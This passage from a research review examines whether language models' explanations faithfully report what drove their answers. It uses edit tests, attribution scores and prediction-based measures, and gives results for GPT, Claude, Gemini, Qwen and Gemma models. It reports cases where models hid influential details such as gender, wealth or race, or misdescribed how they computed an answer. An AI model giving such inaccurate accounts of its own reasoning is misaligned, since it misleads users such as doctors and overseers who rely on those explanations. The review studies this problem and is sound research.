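In an invented example, one model writes detailed explanations (T = 0.9, F = 0.3) and another writes brief ones (T = 0.5, F = 0.05). If half of all edits change the answer (k = 1), the detailed model scores 0.61 and the brief model 0.50. If only about one edit in a hundred does (k = 0.01), the detailed model scores 0.13 and the brief model 0.20. The ranking reverses only because the experimenter chose different edits, since each model's explanations are equally informative in both cases.

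Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that doesn't depend on k. They asked each model for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and plotted T against F for each length. The area under the outer edge of these points is 0.5 if mentions are uninformative and 1 if they are perfect. Within each model family, larger models scored higher. This result is compatible with Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models depend less on their written reasoning.

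Larger models may also score better because, on simple common-sense questions, a capable model and a person often rely on the same words. A model that has learned to write human-sounding explanations could then score well even if those explanations aren't based on how it reached its answers. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility and warn that their results may not hold when people would disapprove of a model's real reasons.

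Even large models sometimes write explanations that omit an influential word no reader would suspect. In one example, a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the model must judge whether the man is outdoors. Qwen 2.5 72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave "entailment" 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, without mentioning "greyish".

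### Changing a whole concept

Explanations usually refer to concepts such as a patient's age or symptoms, and a single adjective rarely corresponds to one. Matton and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 responses to every version from each of three models, which wrote out their reasoning before answering.

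In one example, researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations often cited the candidates' ages and skills but never their gender.

Matton and colleagues measure a concept's effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another way of comparing two sets of probabilities. For one edit, it is

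D = Σ p(y | edited) × ln[p(y | edited) / p(y | original)]

and they average it over all the edits to that concept. In the invented example above, changing the younger man's age gives 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83, while changing his ST segment gives about 0.04. The age edit therefore counts for over 20 times as much as the ST edit, compared with 6 times as much under total variation distance.

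The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between each concept's effect and the share of explanations that treat it as a reason. Most questions contain few concepts, so the researchers estimated all the scores together in one statistical model, which assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size. The table shows the average scores for 30 questions of each type, with 90% credible intervals, the ranges in which the true values probably lie.

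| Model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |

The oldest and weakest model has the highest score on both sets, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily be wrong.

The results for individual concepts are more useful because they show where an explanation could mislead a doctor. In one medical question, a 19-year-old woman who denies being underweight has collapsed at cheerleading practice, and the model must choose her long-term treatment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never mentioned her mental status on arrival as a reason, though removing it had a larger effect on the model's answer (0.32) than removing any other concept. It always cited her vital signs, which had an effect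 of only 0.07.

A model can score high even when its explanations have a serious omission. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and one of them asks for help. The model must say who is generally incompetent. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 because it usually cited the men's tasks, which had the largest effect. But their wealth had an effect of 0.28, and only 2% of the explanations gave it as a reason.

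On the same question, Matton and colleagues found a pattern that earlier work on this task had not reported. All three models nearly always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models frequently picked the man who asked for help. The question was no less ambiguous without that detail, so the mention of wealth must have contributed to the models' caution. The researchers attribute this caution to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful judgements.

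Siegel and colleagues describe a later study that used pairs of edited cases to look for unmentioned biases in eight leading models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions tasks. The study found known biases involving gender, race and religion, and less familiar ones involving fluency in Spanish, proficiency in English and formality of writing. Testing only the usual demographic categories would have missed the less familiar biases.

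### Attributions, hidden words and reversed questions

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) compares how much each input token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. The paper's measure, CC-SHAP, is higher when the two patterns are more alike. This method does not involve searching for an edit that changes the answer.

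CC-SHAP uses Shapley values, which average a token's effect over different combinations of visible and hidden tokens. Suppose the older man's probability of "yes" is 0.10 when his age and ST segment are both hidden, 0.30 when only the age is visible, 0.20 when only the ST segment is visible, and 0.80 when both are. Revealing the age adds 0.20 if the ST segment is hidden and 0.60 if it is visible, so the age's Shapley value is the average, 0.40. Revealing the ST segment adds 0.10 if the age is hidden and 0.50 if it is visible, so its value is 0.30. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.70, including the part that occurs only when both findings are visible. An input of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰ combinations, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample roughly two per token.

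Parcalabescu and Frank compared CC-SHAP with earlier tests on 11 open models and five tasks. The tests often gave different results for the same model and data, and CC-SHAP agreed most with the word-insertion test. Chat models were more consistent than their base models. They found no clear relationship with model size, unlike Siegel and colleagues, who tested far more models with a different measure.

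CC-SHAP doesn't check the content of the explanation. If the older man's age strongly influenced both the answer and the explanation, the two patterns could match even if the model wrote that his age made heart disease less likely.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy test explanations more directly in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* They ask the model which words mattered, hide those words and ask the original question again. If the model lists the younger man's chest pain and cholesterol but still answers "no" when both are hidden, the list is suspect. The model needs a way to decline, because a model limited to "yes" or "no" may give its original answer by guessing. The prompts for a related test in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) therefore also allow "unknown". Siegel and colleagues note that Madsen's test doesn't limit how many words a model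 can list, so a model could pass by listing every word.

In a 2025 study, Arcuschin and colleagues tested for unfaithful reasoning by reversing comparisons instead of planting hints. For example, an experimenter could ask a model whether the older of two men is more likely to have heart disease, and then, in a separate session, whether the younger is more likely to have it. A model that answers "yes" both times has contradicted itself, and at least one of its explanations supports a false conclusion. If the model does this consistently across many similar pairs, a general preference for "yes" may be causing the answers, and that preference would appear in neither explanation.

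The two questions are equally natural, and the experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer. But the method works only for questions that can be reversed, and the experimenter can't tell from a contradiction alone what caused it. The model might have recalled different facts each time and reported them accurately.

### Noise, wording and unnatural edits

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests based on edited inputs are unsuitable for explanations written by language models. It organises its objections around the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Better experiments can answer some of these objections.

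The easiest objection to address is that answers vary randomly between runs. Researchers can run each version of the input many times, although detecting small effects requires large samples. If a model answers "yes" about half the time, the difference in the share of "yes" answers between two sets of 50 has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. An edit to one record would have to change that share by about 20 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Siegel and colleagues avoid random sampling by always taking the most likely token, but their results describe only the model's most likely replies.

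Repeated sampling doesn't show whether an edit changed the answer because of its meaning or because of a trivial change in wording. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change an answer, and such a change could recur on every run. The experimenter would correctly conclude that the edit affected the answer but might wrongly attribute the effect to the edit's meaning. The word "greyish" may have mattered because of the colour, or because any extra word in that position would have had the same effect. To find out which, an experimenter can try several other words in the same place, or write each edit in several ways and compare its effect with that of edits that preserve the meaning.

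Random insertions also produce strange sentences, and a model may respond to the strangeness. In their 2024 experiments, Siegel and colleagues had a language model rate how natural the edited sentences were and kept the top 20%. In 2025, they found that many sentences in the top 20% were still highly unnatural, so they kept only the top 5%. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used GPT to write 20 insertions for each question, aiming to make them coherent. Matton and colleagues' concept edits should be even more natural.

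Realistic edits also have problems. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that text written by a language model may contain hidden patterns that the tested model responds to. A fluent edit can also produce a medically odd case. If an experimenter changes the younger man's age to 65 but leaves a note about his pregnant wife, the model may react to the combination. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are related, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

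### Answers that do not change

A model may also keep its answer after an edit because it draws on what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite models that still judged whether a text was positive or negative after researchers had removed every word that expressed a feeling. A model might recognise a medical exam question and recall the answer without using the patient's details.

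More samples or more natural edits wouldn't prevent this problem, but it is a weaker objection than the others. If the answer stays the same without the words it supposedly depended on, the explanation is doubtful. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that such a result can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because the input may contain two sufficient reasons. Suppose either the older man's age or his flat ST segment would be enough for a "yes". Changing one at a time wouldn't change the answer, so an explanation that correctly cited both would look wrong in both tests. The experimenter would have to change both together to see that they mattered.

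### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank's objection applies even to a perfectly designed edit. They argue that these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another, not the process inside it. A model could use one set of internal pathways to answer and another to explain, and still produce matching outputs. They say the same of their own measure, although they think it comes a little closer to the model's internal workings.

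Siegel and colleagues (2024) reply that an edit does reveal something about the process. If changing the age changes the probabilities, then the answer depends on age in that context, and an explanation can include or omit that dependence. They add that looking inside a model does not guarantee a sound test, since one method for finding what a model "knows" from its activations often picked up unrelated features.

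Both sides are partly right. When an edit has a large and repeatable effect that the explanation never mentions, the experimenter has found a real omission, regardless of how the model works internally. But a good score shows only that the explanation names the right inputs. Claude's false claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would pass, because it mentions both numbers and changing either one changes the sum. An explanation could likewise correctly name the older man's age and ST segment but misdescribe how the model combined them.

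## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model

The doctor has the model's answer and explanation for the younger man, and her next patient resembles him in most respects. If the explanation describes how the model decides, it should help her predict the model's answer for the next patient. A simulatability test measures whether explanations help with such predictions. A person or another model guesses the explained model's answers, and the experimenter compares the guesses with the actual answers. Nobody has to judge whether the explanation "mentions" a particular detail. An explanation can also fail the test if it names the right findings but misdescribes how they combine.

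### Explanations that give away the answer

The simplest version of the test uses the case the model has just explained. The predictor sees the younger man's record and guesses the model's answer, then guesses again after reading the explanation. Suppose the explanation is "The findings indicate that this man does not have heart disease." It gives no reason, but anyone who reads it will correctly guess that the model answered "no."

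Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to correct for this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They checked whether a predictor could recover the model's answer from the explanation alone, without the input. If it could, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then measured the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averaged the two:

adjusted score = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

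Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the other 20 lower it from 60% to 55%. The overall gain is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × (−5) = 23 percentage points. The adjusted score averages the two groups equally, which gives (30 − 5) / 2 = 12.5, so leaking explanations get half the weight however many there are. The method also can't distinguish an explanation that states the answer from one whose reasons support the answer strongly enough for a reader to work it out.

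### Generality and precision

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* avoids much of this problem by asking about other inputs. In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly. But when the researchers asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, GPT-4 answered "no". The explanation was factually correct, but it would lead a reader to predict the wrong answer from the model.

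The researchers had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation of a yes/no answer. Human annotators then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each follow-up, using common sense to fill gaps, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it didn't. They scored the rest in two ways:

precision = follow-ups where the model gives the implied answer / follow-ups with an implied answer

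generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of follow-ups with an implied answer

If the younger man's explanation implies an answer for eight of ten new patients, and the model gives the implied answer for six of those eight, precision is 6/8, or 75%. If the average similarity between the eight records is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, generality is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. An explanation that included his whole record could be very precise, but it would apply only to patients almost identical to him.

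GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached a precision of about 80% on yes/no questions, and chains of thought did not do substantially better than post-hoc explanations. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Precision doesn't measure how much the explanation contributed, because people might have guessed many of the answers without reading it.

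### Measuring the improvement

Mayne and colleagues compare predictions with and without the explanation. In both conditions, the predictor sees the original record, the model's answer to it and a new record. An explanation therefore gains nothing by giving away the original answer. The researchers divide the rise in accuracy by the largest rise possible, which gives the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

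NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, NSG is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33, which means that the predictor makes a third fewer errors. The same 10-point gain would give 0.20 from a starting accuracy of 50%, and 1 from 90%. A score of 0 means that explanations made no difference to accuracy, and a negative score means that they lowered it. The score is unstable when the starting accuracy is very high. For example, a fall from 98% to 97% gives −0.5.

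The choice of new records matters as much as the formula. If they differ too much from the original, the predictor needs to know the model's assumptions about the world, which no explanation of a single answer could cover. Mayne and colleagues therefore grouped numbers such as age into bands and paired existing records that differed in at most two features. This avoids the odd combinations that editing one detail at a time can produce, such as an executive in the company's lowest salary band.

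The researchers took 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, which cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, bank marketing, employees leaving a company, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The employee records are synthetic and software generated the dilemmas, although the researchers present all seven datasets as natural data.

### Results for 18 models

In January 2026, the researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five models made the predictions, four of which were among the 18. Explanations improved the predictors' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table shows eight of the models. Its last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

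| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
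| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored highest. Scores rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. Letting a model reason for longer helped little or not at all.

The researchers also tested versions of the open model Olmo 3 saved at different stages of training. The score stayed flat or fell during the early stages, then rose during the later ones, which included training on preferences between answers. At least for this model family, the scores show no sign that training on people's ratings makes explanations less accurate, as Agarwal and colleagues suspected it does.

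The gain also depends on the predictor. Qwen3-32B, the weakest, improved from 65.0% to 76.9% (an NSG of 34%), while Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, improved from 79.4% to 84.2% (an NSG of 23%). A better predictor can infer more from the original answer alone, so the explanation adds less.

Part of the gain came from predictors less often expecting the answer to change when it didn't. When the explained model gave the same answer to both records, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. A predictor that sees two slightly different records may assume that the difference matters. An explanation can correct this by making the original answer look well supported, even if the reasons it gives are not the ones the model used.

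### Misleading explanations and moral dilemmas

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate was about 6% to 9% for the larger models and 13% to 15% for the two smallest models they list. This term is somewhat too strong, because the definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of these explanations may have failed to help without misleading anyone.

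For example, in one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier and kill its four male passengers, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it is generally better to stay on course than to swerve into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

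A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted the second choice wrongly. Both models chose the option that killed the men in both versions, and neither gave gender as a reason when explaining its first choice. Each model answered each version only once, so one switch could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for two models switching in the same direction.

Across the seven datasets, the average NSG for all 18 models was lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and highest on diabetes, at 42.8%. For some models, explanations of moral choices made predictions less accurate. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, equivalent to a fall in accuracy from 70% to about 61%. In a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, Qwen3-32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%. But the datasets differ in difficulty and in how the researchers built the pairs, so the low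 scores can't be attributed to the moral content alone.

The other datasets offer little evidence that models systematically hide the influence of protected characteristics. In the income task, misleading explanations were about equally common whether or not the two records differed in race, sex or age. In the breast cancer task, they were 1.83 times as common when the records differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have difficulty describing how they use such task-specific features.

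### The ceiling set by random variation

Some prediction errors come from variation in the model's answers rather than from the explanation. If the model answers "yes" to the older man's record in 80% of runs, even a predictor that knows this can be right at most 80% of the time, by always guessing "yes". To find out how much this matters, the researchers ran two models many times on every new record and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always guesses the model's most common answer.

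For Qwen3-32B, the ideal predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8%, while explanations reached 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. The explanations therefore achieved 46% and 38% of the possible improvement, and random variation accounts for less than half of their shortfall from 100%.

A faithful explanation should also show when the model could easily have answered differently, but doing so doesn't raise its NSG score. In one dilemma with five deaths on each side, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was picking the first option arbitrarily because it had to choose. If that was true, the explanation was faithful but almost useless for predicting the next choice. An experimenter would have to run both versions of the dilemma repeatedly to check whether the choices varied.

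### Swapping in another model's explanation

A sensible explanation of why someone might have heart disease could help a predictor regardless of who wrote it. To test whether a model's own explanations help more, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the original question. They compared only the top three models in each family.

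| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Advantage in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

One case shows how the advantage can arise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a recently hired employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 attributed this mainly to her short time at the company, and Sonnet to her low salary and junior post given her age and degree. In the second record, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly anticipated each model's second prediction when they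 read that model's own explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. The advantage is small but consistent across model families. Explanations from another model improved predictions 88% to 95% as much as the model's own explanations did, so most of the benefit came from information that any competent model could supply about the same answer.

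The source of the remaining advantage is also uncertain. A model that reasons before replying can draw on its reasoning trace when it writes the explanation, which is only a weak form of self-knowledge. The Gemma models don't write such traces but still had an advantage, though the smallest of the five. Their advantage shrank to 0.8 points when the researchers included every model in each family instead of only the top three. GPT-5.2 kept an advantage of 8.9 points with reasoning switched off, but the interval was wide, from 4.5 to 13.2.

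A model could also do better without observing its own processing. If training has given GPT-5.2 a tendency to treat a short stay at a company as important, that tendency will affect both its predictions about employees and the reasons it writes down. The two would match even if the model made up new reasons each time. That match would show self-consistency, which Parcalabescu and Frank distinguish from faithfulness.

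The comparison was also an easy test for self-explanations, because the outside models were explaining their own answers, not the other model's. A harder test would show an outside model hundreds of GPT-5.2's answers and then ask it to explain a new one. Until self-explanations help predict a model better than explanations produced this way, there isn't enough evidence that they contain information no one could get from the model's inputs and outputs.

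The choice of predictors also adds some doubt. The researchers say they excluded predictors related to either model, but their formula for swapped explanations excludes only those related to the model that wrote the explanation. If they followed the formula, the results in the two columns come from partly different sets of predictors.

### When people make the predictions

All of these predictors were language models, but the doctor is a person. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both language models and people as predictors in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need general knowledge and a little reasoning. Twenty-eight university student volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a question and predicted its answer to a related one. In a second phase, they did the same task but also saw GPT-4's explanation.

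Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. They made at most 100 predictions for each of seven types of follow-up question, so the increase amounts to at most 14 more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They always saw the explanations in the second phase, so practice may have contributed to both increases.

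The volunteers did worst on follow-ups that changed a condition of the original question. GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, because they differ in shape and weight, would get damaged and exist to honour acting. The follow-up question was whether they could if someone altered them to match the pins' size, shape and weight. The explanation doesn't indicate which of its reasons are decisive, so it helps little here. On questions of this type, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

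Explanations also led some volunteers away from a correct guess. One read that a mail carrier's job is less dangerous than some others, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. The comparison was plausible, but it didn't determine GPT-4's answer.

With explanations, accuracy in the same study rose far more for the model predictors than for the volunteers, by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 points for GPT-4.1, but the gains aren't comparable. The models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as an error, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%, mostly because it answered more questions. It answered 56.6% of them without explanations and 91.4% with them. On the questions it answered, its accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%.

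This makes it risky to assume that the gains Mayne and colleagues report would carry over to people. Their predictors had to choose an answer, so that problem doesn't affect their results. But they never tested people, and in the StrategyQA study the model predictors agreed with the volunteers' guesses only about 60% of the time. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* did find that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, but those annotators judged what an explanation implied, which is a narrower task than predicting what a model will do.

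The tasks differ too. The answer to a follow-up to a general-knowledge question often depends on a fact the explanation doesn't mention. Patient records share the same list of features, so an explanation that ranks those features for one record applies directly to the next. Doctors might therefore gain more than the volunteers did, but finding out would require running the experiment with doctors.

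### Explanations made from attribution scores

Text that the model did not write could also help predict its answers. For example, a template can turn feature attribution scores into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared such sentences with self-explanations. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about short Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions, and some questions had no answer in the text. The table gives the change in the percentage of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

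| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Attribution scores rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Post-hoc explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Quoting one influential sentence helped predict the model far more than the model's own post-hoc explanation did. Having a language model rewrite the attribution evidence in smoother prose removed most of the benefit. For predicting these models, the content an explanation kept mattered more than how well it read.

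The large gains from chains of thought are harder to interpret. In one example, the follow-up question is when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, but the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5-mini is given a chain of thought stating that the passage doesn't mention the Eastern office, and it correctly predicts that the model will give no answer. That chain reads like a reply to the follow-up question. If many chains were like this, part of the gain would be the same leakage that Hase and colleagues tried to remove.

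Hong and Roth offer some evidence that leakage isn't the only reason explanations help. When they trained smaller models to imitate the answers, chains of thought were the only kind of explanation that consistently helped when added to the training. They also gave GPT-5-mini one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's chains raised accuracy on the other two models by 18.2 points on average, while those models' own chains raised it by 20.3. As in the swap test, most of the useful information was about the task and only a little about the particular model.

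A model's full chain of thought is not always more useful for predicting its answers than a shorter explanation. In Mayne and colleagues' tests on the Qwen 3 family, the explanations in the final reply were consistently more useful. They averaged 135 words, compared with 722 for the reasoning traces, and the models had been instructed to name the most important factors in them. A long trace may help a predictor that needs facts from a passage but make it harder to tell which of eight or ten features counted most.

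### Predicting free-text answers

A doctor may ask for advice instead of a "yes" or "no", and nobody can predict the exact wording of a paragraph. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore break each explanation into small pieces of information and check how many of them reappear:

precision = pieces of the explanation found in the new output / all pieces that should appear there

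Suppose a model recommends four actions to a patient with a persistent runny nose and explains why. Another patient has all the symptoms that the explanation treats as important. If the model recommends only two of the four actions to this patient, the explanation's precision is 50%.

The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo on summarising news articles and on answering medical questions that people sent to a Taiwanese health website. According to human annotators, precision for summaries was 81% with a chain of thought and 89% with a post-hoc explanation. For medical advice, it was 51% and 59% respectively. The model described its general approach to summaries fairly well, but its advice to similar patients left out roughly half of what a reader would have expected from its medical explanations.

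The gap may exaggerate the difference between the tasks. An explanation that a summary "should include the key event" would hold for almost any summary, and precision doesn't account for what readers would expect without the explanation. The medical scores are also less reliable. GPT-4 Turbo split the explanations into pieces correctly 96% of the time for news and 57% for medicine, and only 52 of its 90 new medical questions contained every detail the explanation relied on, so the researchers discarded the rest.

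### Whether better prediction establishes faithfulness

An explanation can improve predictions without describing how the model decides. Suppose the heart disease model relies on age and never uses cholesterol, but its explanations cite only cholesterol. Cholesterol tends to rise with age among real patients, so a predictor who follows the explanations will often be right. Testing on pairs of real records is more realistic than editing a record to change cholesterol alone, but the edit makes it easier to detect that the explanations cite the wrong factor.

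A low score is equally hard to interpret. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* points out that a model's parameters are a perfectly faithful account of its behaviour, but nobody could predict its answers by reading them. An accurate explanation can also add nothing if the predictor would have guessed correctly without it.

The strongest evidence for faithfulness in these experiments is that a model's own explanation helps predict its answers better than another model's explanation does. General medical knowledge can't account for this advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points, which supports the claim that self-explanations contain some information specific to the model. The full gain of up to 36.5% measures how useful explanations are to a particular predictor on particular questions. Training models to increase this gain would reward usefulness, and might or might not also make their explanations more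 faithful.

### What an average hides

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80% over 100 predictions, the explanations may have corrected 10 wrong guesses and spoiled none, or corrected 18 and spoiled 8. The NSG is 0.33 either way, but the second set of explanations is more dangerous to rely on. Averaging across datasets can also hide poor results on one of them. Gemma 3 12B averaged 33.7% across all seven datasets but scored −30.4% on moral dilemmas.

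Although race made no difference on average to how often explanations misled in the income task, a single explanation could still leave out a detail that affected the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman in an executive job who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It predicted that a Black, divorced woman with an otherwise identical record earned less. The explanation for the first prediction mentioned neither race nor marital status, but at least one of them made a difference. Because both details changed, this pair isn't enough to tell which.

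The model's stated confidence helps a little in judging how useful an individual explanation will be for predicting the model. Explanations improved predictions by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence in its answer, 10.2 points for medium confidence and 4.5 points for low confidence. However, high-confidence answers were correct less often than low-confidence ones (57.3% versus 67.8%).

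That last point may matter most for the doctor, because none of the 18 models classified more than 61% of the heart disease records correctly. Even if an explanation taught her to predict one of these models perfectly, the answers she predicted would be wrong for at least 39% of the patients.

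## What people learn from explanations and whether they catch errors

A doctor who uses a model that is often wrong needs to know which of its answers to reject. An explanation helps her if it makes the wrong answers easier to spot, but does harm if it makes every answer look right. To find out which happens, an experimenter has to show people both right and wrong answers and record which ones they accept. Asking readers what they think of an explanation is easier, but it doesn't show whether the explanation helps them catch errors.

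### What readers' ratings can show

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate texts that accompanied answers to questions about overlapping events. Each person saw five examples of one kind of text. A quarter read reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The others read summaries or post-hoc explanations of those traces, or short texts that an algorithm had assembled from the relevant facts.

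On a scale from 1 to 5, readers gave the traces an average of about 3.4 for qualities such as being easy to follow. They gave the other texts between 4.2 and 4.9 on each of these qualities. They rated the mental demand of the traces at 4.65, compared with less than 3 for the other texts.

The algorithm's texts scored highest, including 4.86 for helping readers understand why the model had reached its conclusion, even though no model had reached a conclusion by writing them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found a similar pattern in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* when they asked people whether a text had helped them understand how a model reached its answer. Readers said yes to 56.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces and to 83.0% of post-hoc explanations that a different model had written after seeing only the question and the answer.

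On the scale that Bhambri and colleagues call "faithfulness", readers rate whether the reasoning has major gaps and whether it agrees with the facts provided. Readers can judge both from the text they are given, but neither is faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The explanation that cited the younger man's chest pain, ECG and cholesterol would score well on this scale, even though it left out the age difference that changed the model's answer.

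Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with one a person wrote for the same question, such as those in the e-SNLI dataset. But the person was explaining why the answer is right, not why the model gave it. If a model relied too heavily on a patient's age, an explanation that accurately reported this would score poorly because it would differ from a cardiologist's.

Ratings do show which texts people find easy to read, but those aren't always the best texts for training a model. When Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on each kind of text, three of the four were most accurate with R1's traces. They conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and write separate explanations for users. A separate explanation would be easier to read, but writing it would create another chance to misdescribe what the model did.

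### Finding the sentence that mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers understand how a trace works. They deleted one sentence at a time from traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 primary-school maths problems, then had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they concluded that it depended on the deleted one.

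Let q be the problem, s₁, s₂, … the sentences of the trace, and M the next sentence that the model writes after a given text. Sentence t depends on an earlier sentence c if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) and M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀) differ in meaning

The model always output the most likely next token, so chance could not change the sentence. Another language model rated the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between.

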